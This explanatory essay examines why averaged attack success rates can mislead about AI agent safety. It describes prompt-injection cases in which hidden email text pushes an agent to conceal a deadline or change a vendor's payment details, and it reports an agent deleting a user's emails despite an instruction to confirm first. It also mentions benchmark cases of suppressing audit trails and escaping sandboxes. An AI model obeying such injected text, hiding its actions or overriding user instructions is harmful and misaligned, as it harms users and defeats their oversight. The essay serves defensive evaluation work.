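# Why average unsafe-action rates can mislead about the safety of AI agents

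## What an unsafe-action rate measures

An unsafe-action rate is the share of test runs in which an AI agent takes an action that the tester has defined as unsafe. If an agent deletes files without permission in 3 of 200 runs, its rate is 1.5%. When every run contains an attack, the rate is called the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use ASRs to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a fix has worked. Whether a rate can support such a claim depends on how the tester measured it.

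### Agents, accidents and attacks

An AI agent consists of at least one generative AI model and software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model tools to act with. This description comes from *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST. The tools may let the agent send email, make payments or run programs, sometimes with no human watching. An agent's mistakes, unlike a chatbot's, can therefore go beyond bad text to actions such as emptying a bank account.

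Some unsafe actions are accidents, with no outsider involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox. It started deleting her email anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of messages. Yue's explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a long history to fit the model's limited working space.

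Other unsafe actions happen because somebody wants them to. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that order food and book travel, separates safety risks (unintended harm from a system's limitations) from security risks (harm from a deliberate adversary). Both count the same in a tally of unsafe actions. But in ordinary use the situation that leads to an accident comes up only by chance, whereas an attacker looks for that situation and uses it again if it works.

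Testers of agents study prompt injection more than any other attack. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. (Security writers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that an attacker types into the system directly.) The attack works because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Nothing inside the model firmly separates the user's orders from the material it is supposed to work on.

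Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. One new message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent does both, the summary looks harmless, and the user misses the deadline. This scenario appears in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Criminals have tried similar attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice, reported by the security company Barracuda, with a hidden block telling the recipient's AI to add a fake priority task: change the vendor's payment details.

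### How a tester scores a run

The basic unit of a test is the scenario, a single test situation with its own task, tools and attacker goal. The tester may run it many times. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, describes the usual form, in which the agent gets a legitimate user task but encounters data containing an attack that pushes it towards a malicious "injection task". The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

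Testers differ in how they decide whether an agent has completed an unsafe action. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checking script for each of its 155 cases. The script searches the files that a run leaves behind for evidence of the unsafe action, such as leaked data or a poisoned memory record. Zheng and colleagues instead gave an AI judge a written rule for each task and had it mark the record of each run 1 (violation) or 0 (no violation). Two people then checked every verdict and changed fewer than 5%.

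The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured rate. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no trace of it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues report. Counting the action alone would have nearly doubled the rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a different strict test. A run earns 0.4 points if the agent calls exactly the tool the attacker wanted and up to 0.6 more for matching the attacker's arguments, and it counts as a success only if it scores above 0.99. An agent that sends the attacker's email with a few words changed would therefore count as having resisted.

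Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester should expect to report is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected scores come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. With rare failures false alarms can swamp everything else. Take an agent with a true rate of 0.6% and a judge that catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of the safe runs: the reported rate will be about 1.6%, most of it error.

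### The tester chooses the weights

Leaving judge error aside, an unsafe-action rate is a weighted average. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the agent acts unsafely in scenario $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight of that scenario, with all weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{rate} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

For a given attack and definition of "unsafe", the $p_i$ are properties of the agent. The tester sets the $w_i$ by choosing which scenarios to include and how many runs each one gets.

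*Risky-Bench* has 750 tasks, with 50 for each of five routes of attack in each of three domains, so each route carries a fifth of the total weight. One route is the agent's codebase. Using it requires the ability to rewrite the agent's governing instructions, and it is implausible that a fifth of real attackers can do this. The weights matter because an agent's attack success rate (ASR) can vary widely by route. Qwen-Plus, one of the seven agents that Zheng and colleagues tested, had an ASR of 14% against attacks through the user's message in travel booking and above 80% under attacks on tool feedback and the codebase. Moving some weight from the codebase to the user's message would lower its overall ASR with no change to the agent. *SkillSafetyBench* has weights of this kind too, though smaller ones. It includes seven cases in which the agent suppresses audit trails and four in which it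 escapes a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs), so suppressing audit trails counts 1.75 times as much as escaping a sandbox.

Equal coverage is a sensible default for a tester who wants to find many kinds of weaknesses, but the average should be labeled with what it measures. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed items from performance across the wider population of similar items, and notes that the two require different calculations of uncertainty. The situations an attacker creates may not resemble a sample from either.

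### Three rates that share a name

Even for a fixed set of scenarios, "attack success rate" can refer to at least three different numbers. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of four scenarios and succeeds 0, 0, 1 and 5 times.

- The **attempt-level rate** is successful attempts divided by all attempts, pooled over scenarios: 6 out of 40, or 15%.
- The **scenario-level rate** is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded: 2 out of 4, or 50%.
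- **ASR@k** is the average chance, over scenarios, that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Treat the observed frequencies as the true chances and the attempts as independent. With two attempts, the chances are 0, 0, 19% and 75%, so ASR@2 is 23.5%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that ASR without a suffix usually means ASR@1, the success rate for a single attempt. In the example, ASR@1 equals the attempt-level rate of 15% only because every scenario received the same number of attempts. If the attacker makes 70 attempts in the fourth scenario instead of 10, and still succeeds half the time, the attempt-level rate rises to 36% while ASR@1 stays at 15%.

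Published figures use different denominators. Dziemian and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts, while *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* counts scenarios. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%) and Gemini in all 37. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus when measured by attempts, but not quite three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The scenario comparison is not perfectly fair either, because Gemini received more attempts, and extra attempts can raise a scenario-level rate but not lower it.

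An attempt-level rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. The study counts 8,648 successes among 271,588 tries, or 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%. Participants also chose where to spend their effort, so their choices partly determined the weights in the pooled figure.

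### What has to stand beside the number

An ASR means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can access and what budget they have. The competition's attackers controlled one fixed piece of text, but they could read the conversation leading up to it and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to find out this kind of information themselves. The attacker budget is counted in attempts, queries, time, money or skill, and it matters because repeated attempts make a breach more likely. When CAISI ran each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

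Readers also need to know whether the attacks could adapt to the system under test. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, and most reported attack success rates still come from such tests, according to *AutoPI* (2026). An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and its observed behaviour. Real adversaries do this continually, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses, which is a large part of why security researchers distrust static scores.

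Chance also affects the measured rate. An agent with no failures in 100 runs has a measured rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, often 95%.

### From rate to risk

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent wants to know how much harm to expect from it. For that, two more quantities have to enter the sum:

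$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{situations}} \text{exposure} \times \text{chance of failure} \times \text{harm}.$$

Exposure is how often a deployed agent meets a given kind of situation. For example, an email agent might sort 1,000 newsletters a month and misfile 0.1% of them, losing $20 each time. It might also handle two requests a month to change a supplier's bank details and wrongly approve 5% of them, losing $50,000 each time. Newsletter errors would then average one unsafe action a month, with an expected monthly loss of $20. Bank-detail errors would average one every ten months, with an expected monthly loss of $5,000. A test that ran one scenario of each kind equally often would give an average unsafe-action rate of 2.55%, which is not enough to calculate either loss.

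The plain rate counts every unsafe action as 1, regardless of how much harm it does. CAISI's average of 57%, for an agent built on a 2024 model, covered five attacker goals. It gave sending an innocuous email to a stranger the same weight as downloading and running a malicious script.

The plain rate uses the tester's weights instead of exposure, and those weights may be a poor match for deployment. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue's OpenClaw agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before it started on her real one. For attacks, exposure is often unknown. Barracuda, for example, did not say how widespread the phishing campaign it analysed was. Better data would not reveal a fixed level of exposure to attack, because exposure depends on what attackers decide to do, and they may decide after studying the agent.

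### Two email agents

In an invented example, a company is choosing between two email agents, A and B. A tester runs both agents on the same 100 scenarios, each the same number of times. Each scenario includes an email with a hidden prompt injection. Assume for now that the measured rates are exactly right.

Agent A fails 1% of the time in each of 100 scenarios, so its average is 1%. Agent B never fails in 98 of the scenarios but fails 30% of the time in the other two, so its average is (2 × 30%) / 100, or 0.6%. Judged by the average, B is safer, with 40% fewer unsafe actions than A.

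An attacker who can choose the scenario succeeds against A on the first try 1% of the time, whichever scenario they pick. Against B, the attacker picks one of the two weak scenarios and succeeds on the first try 30% of the time. This rate is higher than B's average only because the weights have changed from 1/100 for each scenario in the test to the whole weight on one.

The reversal requires an attacker who knows where B is weak and can create that situation. For an attacker who picks scenarios blindly, the tester's weights give the chance of success on the first try, which is 1% against A and 0.6% against B, so B is the harder target for that attacker.

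## Why security researchers distrust security scores

Agent B's low average is misleading only because an attacker can target its two weak scenarios. Computer security researchers have dealt with such attackers for decades, and many doubt that a number can express how secure a system is. They have several objections, which do not all apply to the same scores.

### Brittle software

Manufacturers rate a safe by how long it holds out against a burglar. A thicker door takes longer to drill through, so a buyer can roughly predict a safe's strength from its construction. Software has no property like thickness that predicts its strength. A program may withstand thousands of attacks and then fail against one that exploits a bug, and security programs have bugs like any other software.

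The usual remedy is to layer several defences, but this often helps less than expected. If a lock has three dials of 100 positions each and opens only when all three are right at once, a thief may need 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or a million. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief can solve them one at a time and needs at most 300. Layers of software defence tend to resemble the dials that click, because an attacker can often buy a copy of the product, study it in private and defeat one layer before starting on the next. The effort needed for each layer then adds up instead of multiplying, so the total stays small if each layer is easy to defeat.

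Some defences make a particular attack much harder. For example, a system can randomise where a program keeps its data in memory, which hinders attacks that overwrite this data. But an attacker blocked by this defence can try a different attack, such as typing database commands into a web form that passes them on unchecked. A tester could measure the effect of the randomisation accurately and still know little about how hard the whole system is to break into.

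This argument applies most strongly to scores for whole systems. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) points out that cryptographers can measure the strength of their basic building blocks very well, while measurement of whole systems lags far behind. The standard analysis of a cipher assumes that the key stays secret. If a bug elsewhere in the software leaks the key, as the Heartbleed bug could, the attacker can read everything encrypted with it, even though the cipher is as strong as before.

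### Measures without validation

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure security. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed much of the work from 1981 to 2008 and examined how researchers had validated their results. Few had compared their methods with other methods or with real data, and Verendel found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods were valid. He could not say what valid results existed about operational security, meaning the security of systems in use.

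Verendel also found that many of the assumptions came from other fields and had little empirical support in security. One of those fields is reliability theory, whose assumptions can fail in security. If two pumps each fail on one day in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Two firewalls that share a bug do not fail independently, because an attacker who uses it to get past one can get past the other.

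In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, the security specialist Adam Shostack replied that the claim Verendel had tested, that numbers can correctly represent "security", was too broad. Shostack would reject the same claim about health, although many aspects of health are useful to measure. He added that a measure can be useful without being correct, and suggested the more modest hypothesis that quantification can make the confidentiality of information less bad. A reader of his blog answered that Verendel had criticised only attempts to quantify security as a whole, and had never called quantification hopeless. If that reader is right, Shostack and Verendel disagree about little.

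The history of password scores supports Shostack's point about partial measures. A 2004 NIST guideline judged password strength by a rough but plausible estimate of entropy (unpredictability). In 2010, Weir and colleagues found that the estimate was a poor match for how well passwords actually resist guessing, according to Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). NIST dropped the entropy reasoning in 2017, according to Van Oorschot's *Science of Security* (2018). A better measure is the number of guesses a particular cracking program needs to find the password. Pendleton and colleagues count password measures among the few kinds of security metric that researchers understand fairly well. They warn, however, that cracking programs differ greatly, so a defender who is unsure about the attacker should try several.

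Only real cracking attempts exposed the fault in the entropy score. The equivalent for a whole system would be a measure of how well it resists attack. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues called for such a measure in *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1993). They complained that the security levels of their time reflected only how many safeguards the developers had put in. They wanted a measure like those used in reliability, where engineers measure how often a machine fails. It might be the rate of breaches in operation, or the probability of completing a given mission without a breach. Machine failures depend on how long the machine runs, but breaches also depend on how hard somebody tries, so the group went on to study the attacker's effort as a unit of measurement.

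The proposal describes the right quantity, but the data is difficult to collect. In *On measurement of operational security*, Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues ran a pilot experiment just to find out whether collecting it was feasible. Verendel's survey, published 16 years after the original proposal, included methods borrowed from reliability theory, but he still could not identify valid results about operational security.

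Data from real breaches can also mislead. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme) reviewed empirical studies of cyber losses and showed that simple statistical relationships can give spurious results. A bank, for example, probably spends more on security than a bakery, but it may still suffer more breaches because more criminals attack it. Someone who compared only spending and breaches would wrongly conclude that security spending causes breaches.

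Organisations cannot wait for researchers to settle these questions. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) still advises them on how to develop measures of whether their policies, procedures and controls are adequate.

### What arithmetic a score allows

Some security scores have flaws that can be found before anyone collects data. *Bad security metrics* (Flater, 2018) starts from the widely accepted view that few security metrics predict outcomes well enough for how people use them. Flater, who works at NIST, applies measurement theory, which studies what numbers can represent and which calculations make sense with them. He argues that the theory lets an organisation reject an intrinsically weak metric before spending much money on it, and can help strengthen other metrics until they have "moderate but verifiable value".

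The basic tool is the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. The simplest scales, as NIST explains in its notes on metrics, only sort things into classes. With a quantity such as mass or time, one can also compare, add and average values. Ratings like "low", "medium" and "high" fall in between because they have an order but no fixed distances between them.

Averaging such ratings can produce almost any result. Suppose an auditor finds two medium flaws in system X, and one low and one high flaw in system Y. The table gives each system's average score under three ways of turning the ratings into numbers, where a higher score is worse.

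| Low, medium, high | System X | System Y | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 | Y |
| 1, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.5 | X |

All three sets of numbers keep the ratings in the same order, and the ratings give no reason to prefer one set over another. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the average which system is worse without more information, such as how much money each kind of flaw is likely to cost.

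A score can also measure the wrong thing even if its arithmetic is sound. One common metric, the attack surface, combines the number and severity of the ways an outsider could attack a system. Pendleton and colleagues note that removing security software can reduce the attack surface without making the system more secure.

Herley and van Oorschot find a similar problem in the claim that a 128-bit encryption key is more secure than a 64-bit one. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it means that users will suffer less harm, whether it is true depends on the attacker. A longer key helps against someone who tries to guess it, if the shorter one could feasibly be guessed, but not against someone who steals it.

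### Why a breach proves more than a quiet year

Suppose a company says its system is secure, meaning that no attacker will ever break in. One break-in would refute the claim, but no number of years without one can prove it, because the first may still be to come. Herley (2016) builds his argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* on this asymmetry. It follows that nobody can refute the claim that a system is insecure, since the predicted break-in may always happen later.

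Herley uses the asymmetry to examine claims about safeguards. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will avoid every bad outcome and $X$ the set of systems with a certain safeguard.

- "The safeguard is sufficient" means that every system in $X$ is also in $Y$. One breach of a system with the safeguard refutes this.
- "The safeguard is necessary" means that every system in $Y$ is also in $X$. To refute this, one would have to find a system that lacks the safeguard and belongs to $Y$. But nobody can observe that a system belongs to $Y$, so no observation can refute the claim.

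Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule that a secure password must be longer, because someone could still guess his password in the future.

As a result, lists of required safeguards tend to grow. A newly discovered attack is a reason to add a safeguard, but no evidence can show that an old one was unnecessary. The demands can become absurd. Herley cites a calculation for a user with 100 accounts who follows the advice to choose a different random password for each. At a moderate strength of 40 bits per password, the user would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. If a score awards points for safeguards, new attacks can therefore raise the score needed to count as "secure", but no finding can justify lowering it.

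A weaker claim is that a safeguard *improves* security. Researchers could test this by comparing people who use the safeguard with people who do not. Fewer losses among the users would support the claim, but finding no difference would not refute it, for three reasons Herley gives. The safeguard may be a backup, like the lifeboats on a ship that has not yet sunk. Attackers may have found an easier way in, and might return to the blocked one later. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference. For example, if an attack hits one user in a million each year and each group contains a million people, a safeguard that halves the risk reduces the expected number of victims per year from 1 to 0.5.

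All three are good reasons, so no finding can disprove the claim. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. If the conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because someone defending the safeguard can always say that the attackers were not motivated enough.

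Herley's argument applies to claims without a time limit. Anyone can check the claim "Nobody will break into this system in the next twelve months" after a year. A claim about a rate under stated conditions is also testable, so the asymmetry leaves plenty of room for measurement, but it rules out concluding from a good test result that the system is secure. Herley accepts the use of probabilities. An attacker who has perfect knowledge and can switch methods without effort or expense is hard to model, but real attackers know less and usually need some effort or money to switch. Once a model includes realistic limits like these, he considers a probabilistic approach very useful in practice.

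### What a proof applies to

Herley and van Oorschot argue that a mathematical proof alone cannot show that a real system is secure, because the proof applies to a model and attackers attack the real system. Only observation can show whether the system matches the model. They are replying to some cryptographers who have held that a proof can show a system is secure even if no test can.

One example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers. Researchers had proved a variant of SSH secure, but others broke it. The proof was correct for its model, which treated all errors as alike, but real programs report errors in different ways. The attackers sent small pieces of encrypted text, watched how the receiving computer reacted to each, and used those reactions to recover the hidden content bit by bit.

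Herley and van Oorschot still see value in proofs. A proof focuses doubt on its assumptions, which makes a guarantee by design much easier to examine than a system with no proof. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line, depends on a few well-understood assumptions. So after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it, researchers could work out where the weakness in its implementation probably was.

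Assumptions about attackers have a similar asymmetry. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers *cannot* do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But Herley points out that no observation will ever disprove an assumption that they *can* do something, such as obtain a company's file of scrambled passwords. Threat models can therefore become steadily more pessimistic without anyone noticing that they have gone too far.

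### A dispute about science

Both of Herley's papers draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a claim is scientific only if observations could refute it. Spring, Moore and Pym argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) that this view of science is out of date. Observations refute a claim decisively only if it is a precise logical statement, and biologists and sociologists seldom make such statements. They more often explain a phenomenon by its mechanism, meaning the parts involved and how they work together. Scientists also don't rely on experiments alone. Meteorologists cannot produce a hurricane on demand, so they rely on what Spring and colleagues call structured observation, which also includes case studies.

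*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Popper's idea and on the work of Imre Lakatos, who described how mathematicians improve a theorem by finding counterexamples to it. The paper recommends that security researchers likewise expect counterexamples to their claims and refine a claim after each one.

Spring and colleagues are right that researchers can learn from more than refutations. A researcher who understands why an attack works can predict that it will work on similar, untested systems. A count of successes alone does not support such a prediction. But the asymmetry remains, because understanding the known ways into a system does not rule out an unknown one.

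The two sides agree that security researchers should state their claims explicitly and stop envying physics and cryptography. Herley and van Oorschot also reject the excuse that intelligent opponents put security beyond the reach of scientific methods. They point out that biologists study pathogens that keep evolving.

### Which objections apply to tests of AI agents

Several of these objections apply to any score that a tester might give an AI agent. Because of the asymmetry, testers who find no working prompt injection have not shown that none exists, whether they counted successes, recorded hours of effort or searched for the worst case. Every test set-up may also differ from the deployed agent in some way that matters, as the model of SSH differed from the real thing. Verendel's demand for validation means that somebody has to check whether agents with better scores cause smaller losses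 in use. Flater's question about arithmetic arises whenever a tester averages ratings of harm. Losses in dollars can be added up, but a tester who averages "low", "medium" and "high" may reverse a ranking by renumbering them.

Arithmetic on attack success rates is meaningful, since a 2% rate means twice as many successes per attempt as a 1% rate. The greater problem is that software is brittle. An attacker needs only one weak spot, and an average such as agent B's 0.6% does not reveal whether there is one. A worst-case score would show B's 30% failure rate, and a measure of effort would show how easily an attacker can exploit that weakness. Both scores can still mislead if nobody has found the weak scenarios yet.

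Multiplying failure rates is even riskier, because the failures may not be independent. Suppose a filter misses 5% of prompt injections and the agent, without the filter, would obey 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, only 0.25% of injections will succeed. But if the filter misses the same wordings that the agent obeys, 5% will succeed, and an attacker who finds one of those wordings can reuse it.

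Predicting from a frequency also requires assuming that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. Herley's remedy is to make claims specific enough for further tests to refute, such as "If attackers pick among these 100 scenarios at random, fewer than 1% of their first attempts against agent B will succeed." "Agent B is safer than agent A" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who is attacking.

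## When a failure rate does track risk

A tester who finds that agent B failed in 0.6% of runs has learned something about those runs. The company choosing between the two email agents wants to know what B will do in its own inboxes. The step from the test to the inboxes is an argument with five premises:

1. The test situations resemble those in use, both in kind and in proportion.
2. The scoring is accurate.
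3. The deployed agent behaves as the tested one did.
4. Nobody selects the situations to make the agent fail.
5. All failures do about the same amount of harm.

When all five hold, the company can compare agents by their rates alone. Suppose the agent will meet $N$ situations and each failure costs $h$. Since the test has the right proportions, the agent will meet scenario $i$ about $N w_i$ times, where $w_i$ is the scenario's weight in the test. If $p_i$ is its chance of failing there, then

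$$\text{risk} = \sum_i (N w_i)\,p_i\,h = N h \sum_i w_i\,p_i = N h \times \text{rate}.$$

An agent with half the failure rate causes half the expected harm. The company can choose between A and B without knowing $N$ or $h$, because these are the same for both agents.

Attackers who look for weak spots violate the premise about selection. The premise about harm fails when the same agent can both misfile a newsletter and redirect a payment. The other three premises can fail even without an attacker.

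### Driverless taxis

The argument works well for the robotaxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, compared with about 180 for Waymo.

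These miles come from the taxi service itself, so there is no gap between test and use. Finding comparable human driving is harder. Waymo built its benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the same cities, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Crash risk varies within a city, and the taxis go where customers want to go, so the benchmark gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

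The comparison also needed a correction for unreported crashes, because Waymo must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while human drivers often do not call the police. US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raised the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit its cities and that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

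The remaining premises look reasonable. Other road users have little to gain from making a taxi crash, and drivers who run red lights don't choose junctions that confuse the software. The average also doesn't hide a surplus of the worst crashes, since Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. A smaller independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

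Even here, the rate applies only to driving similar to that on which it was measured. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections (15 versus 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 versus 169). In a city where rear-end crashes make up more of the total, the overall reduction would be smaller even if the cars drove just as well.

The benchmark behind the 82% figure leaves out freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The pause does not contradict the 82%, both because of this exclusion and because a car can enter a construction zone without injuring anyone. But a passenger would have been wrong to take the 82% as a measure of Waymo's driving in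 general.

### One email to ten thousand inboxes

An average can also be the right measure of an attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that an attacker can email the same prompt injection to a thousand inboxes without knowing whose they are.

Suppose a criminal sends one such email to 10,000 inboxes without knowing which agent guards each inbox or what the agent is doing when the email arrives. If the recipients' situations are spread evenly over the tester's 100 scenarios, the criminal can expect to compromise 100 inboxes if agent A guards them all and 60 if agent B does. B is therefore safer against this attacker, and also against one who picks scenarios blindly.

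The 60 is an expected value, and the actual number may vary a lot between campaigns. All of B's failures occur in its two weak scenarios, which cover 200 of the inboxes. If each of those 200 agents obeys or resists independently, nearly every campaign will compromise around 60 inboxes. If a given wording instead works on all 200 or on none, three campaigns in ten will compromise 200 inboxes and the rest will compromise none. The average is 60 in both cases. An insurer covering many campaigns could use that average, but a firm preparing for its worst day would also want to know how much the results vary.

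To track risk, the failure rate must be an average across victims for the email the criminal actually sends. A benchmark's average over 1,000 different emails is a good substitute only if the criminal's email is typical of them. It is less likely to be typical if the criminal tries several versions on a private copy of the agent and sends the most effective one.

### Whether the test resembles use

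Agent B's advantage over A depends heavily on the mix of situations. B's two weak scenarios make up 2% of the test. If they make up a share $s$ of real use, B's rate is 30% × $s$, while A's remains 1%, so B is worse than A once $s$ exceeds 3.3%. A company that often receives the kind of email B handles badly could easily pass that point, and the test's ranking would then be wrong for that company even if every number in the test were exact.

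One remedy is to weight each rate by how often the situation comes up. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest this after reviewing 210 benchmarks. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind. In their example Claude 3 Haiku, an older chatbot, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Judged by the test alone, the second problem is about seven times as large. But in a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Their formula then gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The review itself prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.)

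The method assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test requests on the same subject, but real requests may be milder or more cleverly worded. The method also needs data on what people ask, which a company may have for its own inboxes but rarely for attacks.

One model's scores on two editions of a benchmark show how much the contents of a test can matter. The security company Gray Swan maintains the benchmark, a set of prompt injections based on public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the model's score on one edition, and Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5's score on the next.

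| | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Set-up for Opus 5 | No additional safeguards | Standard blocking filters on; an older model, Opus 4.8, answers some requests |
| Success within 1 attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The rate more than doubled, with no reported change to Opus 5. The nine added scenarios could account for the whole increase. If the 28 old scenarios still averaged 2.0% within 15 attempts, the new ones would need to average about 13.5% to bring the overall rate to 4.8%. The added attacks may also have been stronger.

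The changed set-up could also be a cause, because Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 5 on the earlier edition (5.5% within 15 attempts). But Anthropic found that handing requests to an older model did not make attacks on this benchmark more successful. That makes the set-up a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic's figures are for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, not Opus 5.

Neither score predicts how often attacks will succeed against a particular customer. Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on several models, so the list contains strong attacks rather than a sample of what arrives in an ordinary inbox. The success rate also varies with the kind of work. On the later edition, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time overall, but 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it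 called tools directly. A company that uses the agent only for screen work should expect about four times the overall rate from the same attacks.

Rankings may change less than the rates do when the test changes. Opus 5 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 on the earlier edition (2.0% against 2.6%) and somewhat better than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on the later one (4.8% against 6.5%). But a ranking can be unfair if the models were tested under different conditions. Gray Swan tested Claude models without special protection against prompt injection, while it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such protection. Attackers in the competitions had also tailored their attacks to the models they faced, which made those models look worse than models that had not taken part. Anthropic marks Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the earlier edition as not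 directly comparable for this reason, and its later card omits models that the competitors had targeted.

Chouldechova and colleagues consider such problems common. They conclude that comparisons of attack success rates often involve unlike tests or rely on measurements of low validity, and that the differences often come more from measurement choices than from the quality of the attacks. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use this finding to argue that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, should require researchers to disclose enough for others to rerun their safety tests. Disclosure would let readers see when two tests are too different to compare, though it would not make them comparable.

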